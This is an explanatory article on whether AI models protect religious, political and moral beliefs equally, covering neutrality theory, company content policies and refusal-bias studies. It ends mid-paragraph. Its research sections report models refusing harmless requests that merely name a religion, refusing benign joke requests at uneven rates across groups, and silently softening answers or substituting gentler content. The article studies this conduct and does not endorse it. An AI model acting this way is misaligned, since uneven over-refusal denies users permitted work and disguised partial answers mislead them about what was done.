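# Should AI models protect all beliefs equally? Neutrality between religious, moral and political beliefs in refusals and content rules

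## What would it mean for an AI model to be neutral between beliefs?

The standard of neutrality between beliefs concerns how an AI model handles requests about different religions, moral outlooks and political creeds. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude carry out most requests and decline the rest, and requests to mock or attack other people's beliefs are borderline. Suppose one user asks for a mocking limerick about Muhammad, and others make the same request about Jesus, Joseph Smith (the founder of Mormonism), Karl Marx and veganism. A model could write all five limericks, or none. It could also write the ones about Marx and veganism, soften the one about Jesus and decline the one about Muhammad, but then its developer would owe an explanation for the difference.

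Each of the five targets stands for a *belief system*, a connected set of religious, moral or political convictions that people live by. The term includes non-religious convictions such as atheism, veganism and socialism. *Matched requests* are identical except for the belief or group they are about. Researchers need them because a single refusal reveals little. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out that declining requests on only one side of politics can make a model biased as a system, even though declining to answer looks neutral.

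*Refusal* means declining, in whole or in part, to do what a user asks. Researchers define partial refusal in slightly different ways. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) counts answers that follow the instruction while disowning it. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) includes any answer that complies but adds a disclaimer or an ethical remark. A model may also sidestep the request, which Fisher and colleagues call avoidance, as when a user asks for a limerick about Muhammad and gets a gentle poem about humour and faith. A count of flat refusals would miss the difference between a mild verse about Muhammad that follows a paragraph on respect and a sharp verse about Marx with no preface.

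### Where refusals come from

Some refusals come from a *content rule*, a written policy on which requests a model should refuse or which posts a platform should remove. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a team that drafts such policies, influences the model's training, tests for harmful outputs and enforces the policies in real time.

A policy document affects a model only once developers train the model to follow it. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people (or, in some versions, another AI model) compare or rate sample answers. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, then adjusts the main model so that its answers score well. According to *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025), commercial developers also build their own policies into the reward model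 or a separate cost model, including policies that limit legal liability or protect the brand. The main model learns to avoid low-scoring answers in sensitive areas.

A model can treat beliefs unevenly even when its written policy doesn't call for it. If raters mark jokes about Islam more harshly than jokes about Mormonism, the model will probably learn that difference even if the policy treats the two religions alike. Fisher and colleagues note that the people who supply training data and ratings may introduce biases into a model, often without meaning to.

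After training, developers can also give the model standing instructions, called the system prompt, or run separate filters that check requests and answers and block some of them. Anthropic warns in its usage policy that being blocked "does not by itself indicate a violation". Filters seem to account for a small share of what users see. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, models complied with 21% of the requests, and an error message showed that a filter had acted in 2% of cases. When models did not comply, 70% of the rationales were ethical and 6% cited a policy, while 23% of the responses gave no reason. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical grounds 92% of the time, while GPT-4o, an older model, refused without explanation in 92% of its cases.

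A model that refuses to write a limerick about Muhammad and calls it "disrespectful" may be following a company rule or reproducing its raters' habits, and the reason it gives is weak evidence for either explanation.

### Attacks on persons and attacks on beliefs

An *attack on persons* is content that demeans or threatens people because they hold a belief or belong to a group, such as a verse calling Mormons liars whom no one should hire. An *attack on beliefs* is content that criticises, mocks or rejects a doctrine, text, practice or revered figure, such as a verse ridiculing Joseph Smith's account of the golden plates, from which he said he translated the Book of Mormon.

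As the users worded their requests, all five limericks count as being about beliefs rather than persons. Four target human beings, but those people are long dead and appear in the verse as figures whom others revere or follow. A model could still turn any of the five into an attack on persons by making the living followers the butt of the joke. Rules against attacks on persons usually list *protected characteristics*, traits such as race or religion for which people may not be attacked, and a list can include religion while leaving out politics and diet.

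It can be hard to distinguish an attack on a belief from an attack on the people who hold it. "Only a fool could believe that Joseph Smith found golden plates" is about a doctrine, but it insults everyone who accepts that doctrine. Any firm rejection of a belief implies that believers are mistaken, so a rule broad enough to treat that implication as an attack on people would cover most criticism. But if the sentence counts only as an attack on a belief, writers can demean a group as long as they mention a doctrine. Much depends on whether "fool" is a loose way of saying that the story is implausible or a claim that Mormons are inferior people. A useful check is to swap the target. Few readers would see "Only a fool would give up cheese" as an attack on vegans, and someone who classifies the two sentences differently should be able to give a reason other than sympathy for one group. Some philosophers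 argue that the distinction between attacking beliefs and attacking people fails for religion in particular, because faith can be such a large part of who a person is.

### Liberal neutrality and its rationale

Most arguments for treating beliefs alike borrow from *liberal neutrality*, the view that a state should not favour or penalise its citizens' conceptions of the good life. The philosopher John Rawls, in *Justice As Fairness* (1985), described a conception of the good as a person's final ends and attachments, together with the religious, philosophical or moral view of the world that gives them significance. Islam and Marxism both supply such a view, as does veganism for people who treat it as a guide to living.

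Rawls started from the idea that citizens are free and equal, each able to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. He thought politics could not resolve their disagreements. In a later essay, included in the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism* (2005), he called a plurality of conflicting but reasonable doctrines the normal result of free institutions. A state that acted on one of these doctrines would impose terms that other citizens could not reasonably accept. The only alternative to toleration, he wrote, is "the autocratic use of state power". He therefore looked for principles of justice that people with very different convictions could each endorse, and he traced this search back to the Wars of Religion that followed the Reformation.

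In *Liberalism* (1978), Ronald Dworkin defines liberalism by a certain idea of equality rather than by the causes liberals happened to support. He argues that a government must treat its citizens as equals, and that they hold different conceptions of the good life. A government that prefers one conception, whether because officials think it superior or because more people hold it, does not treat citizens who hold other conceptions as equals. Political decisions should therefore be, as far as possible, "independent of any particular conception of the good life", as Koppelman quotes him in *Ronald Dworkin, Religion, and Neutrality* (2014).

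Koppelman, a critic of the principle, observes that Dworkin said very little to justify it, and that many of its defenders, including Rawls, reached it by generalising from religious toleration. In his view, there are a great many possible versions of neutrality, each with a different set of questions for the state to leave alone, and an abstract commitment to neutrality is not enough to identify the right set.

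Respecting people is also different from being neutral about what they think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* presents this as an objection to neutrality. People are worthy of respect because they can revise their views in the light of argument, so a state that favours a sound view and offers its citizens good reasons for it may be respecting that capacity. Martha Nussbaum, whom the entry quotes, accepts that "respect is for persons, not for their doctrines". But she argues that people build their search for meaning around these doctrines, and that a government that denigrates the doctrines suggests that the believers are worth less than other citizens.

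Both positions in this dispute concern what a government may do, and neither implies that a private citizen wrongs anybody by writing a rude verse about Marx. Rawls explicitly limits his requirement that public reasoning not attack any reasonable doctrine, "religious or nonreligious", to judges, officials and candidates for office, leaving out churches, universities and newspapers. A neutral state can contain a great deal of one-sided mockery, but it may not choose which citizens' beliefs are open to mockery. A developer makes a somewhat similar choice when it decides which limericks its model will write, though a company is not a state, and showing that it has the same duty takes a further argument.

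### Three senses of neutrality

The principle doesn't specify what has to be equal. In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), Alan Patten offers a simple scheme in which a state adopts a policy with certain intentions, and the policy can be expected to have certain effects. One can look for neutrality in the intentions, the policy itself or its expected effects.

The state violates *neutrality of justification* when its fundamental reason for a policy involves a judgement about the value of a particular conception of the good. Patten thinks this standard permits too much. A legislature might establish the majority's church only because citizens will then more readily accept the government's authority, without taking a view on whether the church's teachings are true. Its reason is neutral, but the state has still given one religion official preference. Similarly, a developer that declines only the Muhammad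 limerick, out of fear for its employees' safety, has made no judgement about Islam, but it gives Muslims a protection that it withholds from Mormons.

A policy violates *neutrality of effect* if it makes some conceptions of the good more successful than others and the state does not offset the difference. A conception is more successful if it has more adherents or is easier to live by. Hardly any policy meets this standard. Even freedom of speech and conscience puts dull or unpopular creeds at a disadvantage, because they would keep more followers if people could not leave. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts that Rawls also gave up on this kind of neutrality, judging it "undoubtedly impossible".

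Patten's own proposal is *neutrality of treatment*, which requires policies to be equally accommodating of rival conceptions of the good. Taxing the goods that one way of life needs at 15% and the goods that another needs at 25% is unequal treatment, whatever the motive and even if nobody changes their way of life as a result. He also gives the example of a local authority that opens a field to any team sport in a town with plenty of softball players and only a handful of people who want to play cricket. The cricketers may never get a game together, but the policy is still neutral in treatment because both groups have the same right to the field. Patten's reason for wanting this kind of neutrality is that people should have a fair opportunity to live by the convictions they actually hold. He thinks this reason is weighty, though other considerations can sometimes outweigh it. He does not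 extend it to creeds that are hostile to other people's self-determination, so on his account a model is not being unfair to Nazis just because it mocks Nazism.

The five limericks show how a model can be neutral in one of the three senses but not in another. The table counts distress as an effect because it is the effect most people have in mind in this debate. It is not quite what Patten means by an effect, since a Muslim who hates the verse can pray and fast as before.

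| Rule for the five requests | Justification | Effect, counting distress | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write all five, because users may joke about any belief | Neutral | Unequal: heaviest on those who hold the figure sacred | Neutral |
| Decline all five, because mockery is unkind | Neutral | Spares all believers; the cost falls on satirists and critics | Neutral |
| Decline only the Muhammad limerick, for fear of violence | Neutral | Depends on how Christians, Mormons, Marxists and vegans react | Not neutral |
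| Decline enough of the more hurtful limericks to even out the distress | Neutral | Roughly equal, if the developer measures distress correctly | Not neutral |
| Decline the three about religion, because faith is worth more than politics or diet | Not neutral | Unequal | Not neutral |

Many Muslims regard mockery of Muhammad as a grave wrong, while probably few vegans feel the same about jokes about vegan food. Applying the same rule to both will therefore affect Muslims more. A developer that wanted to equalize the distress would have to set different rules for different beliefs and revise them whenever feelings changed.

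Neutrality of treatment is probably the most workable of the three for a model, because a tester can check it by sending matched requests. But a model can satisfy it by writing everything or by declining everything, so it cannot settle how permissive a model should be. Another limit is that it requires a way to judge whether two groups received the same thing. Patten concedes that his view depends on measuring what a policy gives each group separately from what results. That is easy with money or access to a field, but much harder with verse. A limerick about Marx's beard and a limerick about Muhammad's marriages have the same metre and rhyme scheme, but few people would accept them as equal treatment. Some philosophers have replied to Patten that his version has the same weaknesses he finds in the other two.

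A newer proposal, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), defines neutrality by the audience's approval. For a question with two opposing sides, it scores each possible answer by how much each side approves of it. It rules out any answer that could gain approval from one side without losing any from the other, then picks the remaining answer whose two scores are closest. In the study, 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 contested issues. Answers with a short paragraph for each side most often came out best, and the average gap in approval between the sides was below 5%. This method works for a question about gun control but does not carry over well to the limericks, because a verse that gives Marx's defenders a fair say is no longer mockery, and a judgment based on approval will change with the audience's feelings.

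### Which beliefs, and what triggers protection

Which beliefs a content rule protects is a separate question from what triggers the protection. A rule may protect only religions, religions and moral outlooks, or every belief system. The trigger may be an attack on people, a likelihood of violence, ridicule of something that believers hold sacred, or offence. An *offence-based rule* restricts content according to how many people it offends or how strongly.

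The offence in question is mostly *belief-based offence*, distress that arises because content conflicts with what a person believes, unlike distress at a smell, a noise or an ugly sight. Some belief-based offence is also *bare-knowledge offence*, which people feel at knowing that something has been said or made, without having seen or heard it. This kind is especially relevant to AI models because a user who asks for the Muhammad limerick in a private conversation may never show it to anyone, and a believer who is upset that the model writes such things has usually not read the verse.

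Groups may also differ in *offence sensitivity*, how readily their members report being offended by a given kind of content. Where they do, an offence-based rule can cover every belief system in the same words and still lead a model to decline a limerick about Muhammad but write one about veganism. A ban on ridiculing any religion applies whether or not its followers are offended, but it doesn't protect Marxists or vegans.

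## What do the published rules of AI companies and platforms protect?

Most published content rules apply to attacks on people, but they differ in which people they cover. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, publishes the most detailed list of protected characteristics. Its policy governs users' posts rather than a model's answers, but it is the easiest place to see what such a list includes and omits.

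### Meta's list of protected characteristics

Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, as of May 2026, bans "direct attacks against people – rather than concepts or institutions" on the basis of ten characteristics: religious affiliation, race, ethnicity, caste, national origin, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability and serious disease. Age is protected only in combination with another characteristic. The policy also protects refugees, migrants, immigrants and asylum seekers from the most severe attacks.

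Meta's list of protected characteristics includes religious affiliation but not political affiliation. The rule therefore prohibits the post "Catholics are vermin" but not "Socialists are vermin", although both attack people and express the same contempt. Socialists still benefit from Meta's general policies, such as those against threats and against harassing a particular person, but they have no protection as a group from this kind of insult.

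The list is harder to apply to people whose convictions are neither a religion nor a party programme. An atheist has no religious affiliation in the ordinary sense, and it is unclear whether the phrase covers having none. The list seems not to cover ethical vegans at all. Other groups are only partly covered. If a post calls Christian socialists vermin, a moderator has to guess whether it attacks their faith or their politics. Someone who wants to insult Muslims can also get round the rule by writing "Islamists" and presenting the insult as political.

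Meta's stated reason for its rule against direct attacks is that people find it easier to speak up if nobody attacks them "on the basis of who they are". This seems to apply to a lifelong socialist as well as to a Catholic, unless religion is part of who a person is in a way that politics is not. Philosophers dispute whether it is. Although the reason refers to how people feel, a moderator has to find a direct attack, and a post can be one even if no Catholic complains about it.

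Facebook has considered protecting beliefs as well as believers. Its slides for a March 2021 policy meeting, *Attacks on Concepts v. People* (2021), set out options for removing hateful speech against institutions, ideas and concepts where there was a real threat offline. Outside groups had told the company that attacks on concepts led to the intimidation and exclusion of people. Enforcement had also been inconsistent, because the wording of a post often doesn't make clear whether it is about a concept or a group. Disputed cases included caricatures of Muhammad and content about conversion therapy. By then Facebook had held six working groups and 115 consultations with outsiders.

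Meta later added a limited exception to its policy. It may remove an attack on a concept or belief associated with a protected characteristic if the attack is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm, intimidation or discrimination against people who share that characteristic. An attack that only offends believers does not qualify. Because the list of protected characteristics includes religion but not political belief, the exception can cover attacks on Islamic doctrine but not on Marxist doctrine, even when Marxists are in danger.

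In January 2025 Meta also began allowing more insults in arguments about religion and politics. GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group that objected to the change, quotes a passage in which Meta observes that people use insulting language when they discuss political or religious topics such as transgender rights, immigration and homosexuality. GLAAD says this allows attacks on LGBTQ people, women and immigrants. The policy now bars users from attacking a person for their religion but lets them be ruder than usual about other people when they discuss religion.

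### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. The current version is dated 29 October 2026. Every rule has one of five levels of authority, which were already in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version of 27 October 2025. Nobody in a conversation can override a root rule, and only OpenAI can change a system rule. Below these are defaults that developers building on the model can change, and defaults that users can change by explicit request. Even hints from the context can override the weakest rules, called guidelines. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly sets aside the guideline against swearing.

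The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 compared the new text with the August 2026 version in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). The revision keeps the levels, and OpenAI still wants to place as many rules as possible at the lowest one to give users latitude and avoid paternalism.

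The revision seems to have changed little on hateful content. OpenAI has had a rule against hateful content directed at protected groups since at least early 2025, when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through that year's first version of the Model Spec rule by rule in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The chapter on refusals is now called "Minimize harm" instead of "Stay in bounds", but 日本時事新聞 reports no change to the rule itself. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The red lines, OpenAI's firmest commitments, are the same as before and include a ban on using its models for persecution.

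"Protected groups" would normally include religious groups but not political ones, though the phrase alone doesn't settle it. The October 2025 version partly addressed this with a separate fairness rule, which required the model to behave consistently across ideologies and political orientations, including when deciding whether to refuse. Under that rule, a model that mocks Marx on request needs a reason to refuse to mock Muhammad.

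OpenAI also kept objectivity as one of its stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. It should therefore answer "Did Joseph Smith find golden plates?" in the same way whether it takes the user for a Mormon or an atheist. The rule does not rule out the limericks, because a user who asks for a mocking verse has explicitly asked for a one-sided one.

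In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI embraced what it calls intellectual freedom, the idea that AI should help people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. The first version of the Model Spec that year included a rule that no topic is off limits. OpenAI also intended the chapter on refusals to cover every reason its models should have for refusing. Offence to believers was not one of them, so a model that declined the Muhammad limerick only because Muslims would dislike it would have been departing from the document. The 2026 text appears to keep this approach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules remain adjustable defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection.

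One addition to OpenAI's Model Spec could make offence a consideration again. Under the value of care, OpenAI now wants the model to follow the social and professional norms of the setting and to consider people other than the user, including those who appear in the work and those who rely on it. The principle is neutral as worded, because a rude verse about Muhammad breaks few norms at a comedy night and nearly all of them in a mosque newsletter, and the same is true of a rude verse about Marx at a comedy night and at a communist party congress. But the model often doesn't know the setting. If it falls back on general norms, it will be applying a strong and widespread norm against mocking Muhammad and hardly any against mocking Marx. The principle is a default, so an explicit request should usually outweigh it. Whether it does depends on training, and OpenAI concedes that its models "do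 not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

Two older provisions permit deliberately unequal treatment of beliefs. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude to restrict the model, trusting that those who restrict it too much will lose out to competitors. A Catholic school could block jokes about the Pope in its own app but allow jokes about Luther. OpenAI may also adapt the model to local law, and it promises to be transparent about significant changes, especially where human rights are at stake. In a country whose blasphemy law protects only Islam, obeying the law could mean declining the Muhammad limerick and writing the other four.

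### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Mowshowitz sees the Model Spec as a set of rules of action and contrasts it with the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, which emphasizes character and virtue. The constitution contains no list of protected characteristics. By default, Claude should treat the public somewhat as a mediator or civil servant would, giving balanced information on contested questions, using neutral terms and generally not volunteering opinions on the most divisive issues. Anthropic's reason is that Claude serves people on all sides of deep moral, political and ideological divides. Anthropic also hopes that people of many religions and worldviews will have reason to welcome Claude, though it says this doesn't mean pleasing everyone.

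None of that settles whether Claude should write a mocking verse. Anthropic lists values for Claude to weigh in such decisions, in no particular order, including creative expression, equal treatment, and political and religious freedom. Creative expression favours writing the limerick about Muhammad. Religious freedom could support either answer, since it includes the freedom to reject a religion as well as to practise one.

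The constitution is more definite about partial refusal. If Claude declines some or all of a task, it should say so, and it should not present a weakened answer as its best effort. A model would break this rule if it silently softened the limerick about Jesus or answered the request about Muhammad with a gentle poem about humour and faith.

Anthropic's usage policy, which binds users rather than the model, is closer to Meta's. The version that took effect in September 2025 bans promoting discrimination based on protected attributes. Its list of examples includes religion but not politics, and ends with a catch-all for other identifying traits. A socialist could claim to be covered by the catch-all, which makes the policy broader than Meta's and harder to predict.

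Google's December 2024 prohibited use policy for generative AI bans hate speech and, separately, harassment, abuse and insulting others, but does not list the groups it protects. Read literally, the ban on insults protects socialists as much as Catholics, and it would also prohibit much ordinary political satire. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes.

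Google's undated guidelines for its Gemini app come closest of all these documents to an offence-based rule, because their stated aim is to help users while avoiding outputs that could cause real-world harm or offence. The detailed rules are narrower and deal with threats, dehumanising statements and calls for discrimination on the basis of legally protected characteristics. Those characteristics vary from place to place. British equality law covers philosophical beliefs as well as religion, so the same statement about vegans might fall under the rule in London but not elsewhere.

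xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has the thinnest rules. Its acceptable use policy of January 2025 is short, concentrates on illegality and serious harm to people, and lists no protected characteristics. A user who wants to insult Catholics and a user who wants to insult socialists are in the same position under it, but the reason is that the policy gives neither group any specific protection.

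The table compares the documents on four questions. "Persons" means the rule covers attacks on people but not mockery of doctrines or revered figures.

| Document | Is religion protected? | Is political or moral belief protected? | Persons only, or doctrines and revered figures too? | Is offence a ground for refusal or removal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Model Spec (October 2026) | Yes, on the usual meaning of "protected groups" | Unclear | Persons | No, though social norms may bring it in |
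| Anthropic, constitution (January 2026) | No list | No list | Left to judgement | Not by itself |
| Anthropic, usage policy (September 2025) | Yes | Not named; perhaps under the catch-all | Persons | No |
| Google, prohibited use policy (December 2024) | Not named | Not named, but the ban on insults covers everyone | Persons | No |
| Google, Gemini app guidelines (undated) | Yes, where the law protects it | Only where the law protects it | Persons | Part of the general aim, absent from the detailed rules |
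| xAI, acceptable use policy (January 2025) | No list | No list | Persons, for serious harm | No |
| Meta, hateful conduct (May 2026) | Yes | No | Persons; beliefs tied to a listed trait if harm is likely | No |

### Satire of a prophet

Read literally, none of the rules against attacks on persons forbids a limerick about Muhammad unless it also attacks his living followers. Most of the rules would bar a limerick that ended by calling all Muslims liars. A verse about his marriages is harder to classify. It concerns a historical figure, and critics of Islam raise the subject in serious argument, but people who want to portray Muslim men as a sexual threat also raise it.

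OpenAI expects the model to decide such cases for itself. The company writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human values to exercise good judgement where their instructions don't cover a case. Worked examples could guide that judgement, but Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new ones several considerations already point to the same answer, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in a difficult case. If he is right, the model's treatment of the verse about Muhammad's marriages will depend more on the habits of the people who rated its training answers than on the published text.

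OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company published the Spec partly so that more people can understand and help shape AI. Constantin notes that with the October revision, OpenAI also invited the public to point out where they disagree with the balance it struck. This is difficult to do for satire of religion, because a reader can accept every rule in the Spec and still not know whether the model should write a satirical verse.

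## Do AI models in fact protect some beliefs more than others?

People began complaining that chatbots guard Islam more closely than Christianity soon after ChatGPT came out. In 2023, just before Holy Week, the journalist Luke Rudkowski publicised an exchange in which ChatGPT made an irreverent joke about Jesus but refused to make one about Muhammad, according to the conservative American media-watch site NewsBusters. The complaint resurfaced in July 2026, when an anonymous Substack author wrote that ChatGPT would write a satirical poem about Jesus, Moses or Scientology in seconds but gave a stock refusal when the subject was Muhammad. The biologist Jerry Coyne quoted her in *The “progressive” biases of ChatGPT* (2026), on his blog Why Evolution Is True.

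Neither report is strong evidence. The passage Coyne quotes includes no transcript, and he didn't try the joke himself. Instead, he asked ChatGPT and Grok about Islam and British grooming gangs, and found ChatGPT's answer more hedged than Grok's.

Another early test of ChatGPT found a different pattern. *Via Jokes, ChatGPT Chooses Which Religious Traditions and Figures Deserve Respect*, published in Religion Dispatches, followed up a Hindu correspondent's complaint that ChatGPT joked about Hindu figures but not about Christian or Muslim ones. ChatGPT told jokes about Krishna, Vishnu, Shiva, Buddha and Zeus, but not about Jesus, Allah or Muhammad. There were exceptions, as it declined to joke about the Hindu mystic Ramakrishna because he was a religious figure, yet told a joke about Fatima, whom it recognised as Muslim. The article suggests that ChatGPT may have been treating Hindu gods as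 mythology rather than religion. Taken alone, this test suggests that ChatGPT protected Christians and Muslims more than Hindus and Buddhists.

Results like these vary partly because models generate text with some randomness, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers at the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 five times for a protest flyer criticising Shigeru Ishiba, then prime minister of Japan. The model complied three times. Any one of those exchanges, posted alone, could have suggested either that Claude protects Japanese leaders or that it doesn't.

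The answer can also change with the wording of the request, earlier messages and the version of the model, which screenshots often don't show. People choose which screenshots to post, too, and a refusal to joke about Muhammad next to a joke about Jesus will spread far more widely than two jokes or two refusals.

### Testing with matched requests

A better test uses many matched requests and counts the refusals. Suppose a tester writes 200 different requests for mockery, each in two versions, one about belief A and one about belief B. The numbers below are invented.

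| | Refused for B | Fulfilled for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused for A | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Fulfilled for A | 6 | 164 | 170 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

The model refused 15% of the requests about A (30 of 200) and 6% of those about B (12 of 200), a gap of 9 percentage points.

The tester then needs to estimate how far chance could have moved that figure. For paired data, the standard error of the gap is the square root of (24 + 6 − (24 − 6)²/200), divided by 200, or about 2.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 4 to about 14 points. The model probably does protect A more than B, but the true gap could be anywhere from less than half the measured gap to about one and a half times it.

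McNemar's test checks only whether the model treats the two beliefs differently at all. It leaves out the 170 pairs in which the model did the same thing both times, because those pairs don't show which belief it refuses more often. In the other 30 pairs, the model refused one belief but not the other. An even-handed model should refuse A in about half of these and B in the rest. Here the split is 24 to 6, and the test statistic is (24 − 6)²/(24 + 6) = 10.8. An even-handed model would produce a value above 3.84 only about one time in twenty, and a value of 10.8 or more about one time in a thousand.

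The 200 requests have to differ from one another. Sending one limerick request 200 times would show precisely how the model handles that limerick, but very little about how it handles mockery in general. Comparing many beliefs also makes it more likely that some gaps will appear by chance. Ten religions make 45 possible pairs, and a tester who checks them all at the usual 5% significance threshold should expect about two "significant" gaps even if the model treats every religion alike.

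A tester also can't determine from the statistics whether a gap in refusal rates is justified. A model might refuse more requests about belief A because its raters sympathised with A, or because people who hold A are in more danger, and the statistics would be the same in either case.

### Jokes and insults aimed at believers

Researchers have found unequal treatment in tests of this kind. The clearest results are for attacks on people, where models protected Jews and Muslims more than Christians and atheists.

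*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, by two researchers at Rutgers University, tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 32,800 requests for harmful text. The researchers took 800 generic requests from WildGuardMix, an existing collection of prompts for testing safety training, and filled in each one with 41 groups in turn, ten of them defined by religion or atheism. One template asks for a blog post suggesting that members of the group are unworthy of education and healthcare.

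All three models refused most often when the targets were Jews or Muslims and least often when they were Taoists. Christians and atheists were repeatedly among the three least protected of the ten groups. The differences across religions were statistically significant in every model, and writing "Jewish people" instead of "Jews" didn't change the result. Gemini's mix of refusals and compliance was nearly the same with its adjustable safety filter off as with the filter set to block only the most clearly unsafe text, so the differences in Gemini probably come from the model's training rather than from that filter.

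These templates ask for things a model should arguably refuse whoever the target is. The inequality therefore left Taoists, Christians and atheists with too little protection, and it didn't stop anyone from criticising Judaism or Islam. The complaint in the screenshots is different because the user wanted a joke that many people would consider legitimate.

The results for partial refusals are much less reliable than those for flat refusals. Each model helped to classify its own answers, and the researchers compared a sample of the labels with those of two human annotators. On a standard measure of accuracy, the labels for flat refusals scored about 98%, but those for partial refusal and for compliance scored only about 55%. The models often labelled answers as having a disclaimer when the annotators had labelled them as plain compliance. The researchers also ran each request only once, although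 the randomness should largely average out over 800 templates per group.

Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) varied the teller of the joke as well as the target in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*. They wrote 80 templates, half benign and half malicious. A benign one asks for a lighthearted joke, from one group's perspective, about another group's funny habits. A malicious one asks for a joke that attacks the target for being stupid. The researchers filled the templates with pairs drawn from 33 identities and sent five models 48,400 requests in total that named both teller and target. Another 13,200 requests named only the target.

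Their main measure is the asymmetric refusal rate. If RR(A→B) is the share of requests that a model refuses when A jokes about B, then:

Asymmetric refusal rate = |RR(A→B) − RR(B→A)|

On average, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 73% of requests for a Christian's joke about a Muslim and 60% of requests for a Muslim's joke about a Christian, an asymmetric refusal rate of 13 points. Both rates are high, given that half the request templates were benign.

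The widest gap between religious identities was between Jews and atheists. Models wrote a Jew's joke about an atheist more often than an atheist's joke about a Jew, by 31 points in Claude 3.5 Haiku and 25 in DeepSeek-Reasoner. The gaps of 15 points in GPT-4o, 9 in Gemini and 4 in Grok 4 were not statistically significant. With only 80 requests in each direction, even a 15-point gap could be due to chance, so smaller tests call for caution. Religion was also one of the categories with smaller gaps. In Claude, the gap between a rich person's jokes about the poor and a poor person's jokes about the rich was 67.5 points.

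Kim and colleagues explain the pattern by social privilege. In their account, models have learned to treat "punching down" at a group with less power as worse than "punching up", and they rank groups by power, with Muslims below Christians. This fits most of the results, including those about wealth and disability, but not all of them. When a request named a Muslim as the teller, Claude refused jokes about Christians 15 points more often than when the request named no teller. Naming a Hindu teller had the same effect, and naming a Christian teller made Claude refuse jokes about Hindus 12.5 points more often. Claude seems to have been more likely to refuse any joke by a member of one religion about another, in addition to applying whatever ranking it had learned.

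The same model refused less often when people joked about their own faith, by 36 points for Muslims and 29 points for Christians. A user who mentions being Muslim may therefore get a joke that another user can't, although the model can't check whether the user is Muslim.

Kim and colleagues want models to consider context. They think a model should refuse a malicious joke whichever group it targets, and shouldn't block a harmless one just because it names a group.

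Some older models refused harmless requests that merely mentioned a religion. In *Divine LLaMAs*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) told models to answer as a believer, such as a practising Muslim or a cultural Catholic, and to name the main emotion they would feel at an event such as a grandmother's death. Llama-2-13b refused 56% of the time when asked to answer as a Jewish person and 32% as a Muslim, but only 6% as a Catholic and almost never as a non-religious person. The problem had largely gone by the next generation. Llama-3-70b refused fewer than one request in a thousand for either Jews or Muslims, and GPT-4o refused none. The Llama-2 figures are therefore no guide to how models behave now, though Jews and Muslims also had the most refusals in the later tests.

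### Differences in warnings and tone

A model can fulfil every request and still treat beliefs differently. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) asked six models 17 questions about each of 400 books. Half of the books had been challenged, meaning that people had formally asked American schools or libraries to remove or restrict them. The models refused 30 times in 40,800 answers, or 0.07%. But warnings were 8 to 15 percentage points more common in answers about the challenged books than in answers about the others, depending on the model.

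Only 5% of the challenged books were on the list for religious reasons, so this is mainly evidence about sex, sexuality and race. Some of the extra warnings were justified, because sexual content was far more common in the challenged books. Still, counting only refusals would have suggested that the models treated the two sets of books alike.

The most detailed evidence on tone comes from advice about changing religion. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models with 14 religious identities, including atheist and agnostic. The simulated user had belonged to one religion for life, now felt drawn to another, and asked for the model's thoughts. Each model answered once for each of the 182 possible changes, counting Catholicism to Buddhism and Buddhism to Catholicism separately, which gave 3,640 answers in total.

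GPT 5.4 scored each answer from 1, for strong discouragement of the move, to 7, for strong encouragement. From these scores the researchers calculated how unevenly each model treated joining and leaving:

Asymmetry = (1/R) × Σ |Jᵣ − Lᵣ|

R is the number of religions, Jᵣ is the average score when the user is thinking of joining religion r, and Lᵣ is the average score when the user is thinking of leaving it. In an invented example, a model scores 5 for joining Catholicism and 4 for leaving it, and 2.5 for joining the Jehovah's Witnesses and 5.5 for leaving them. The differences are 1 and 3, so the asymmetry over these two religions is 2.

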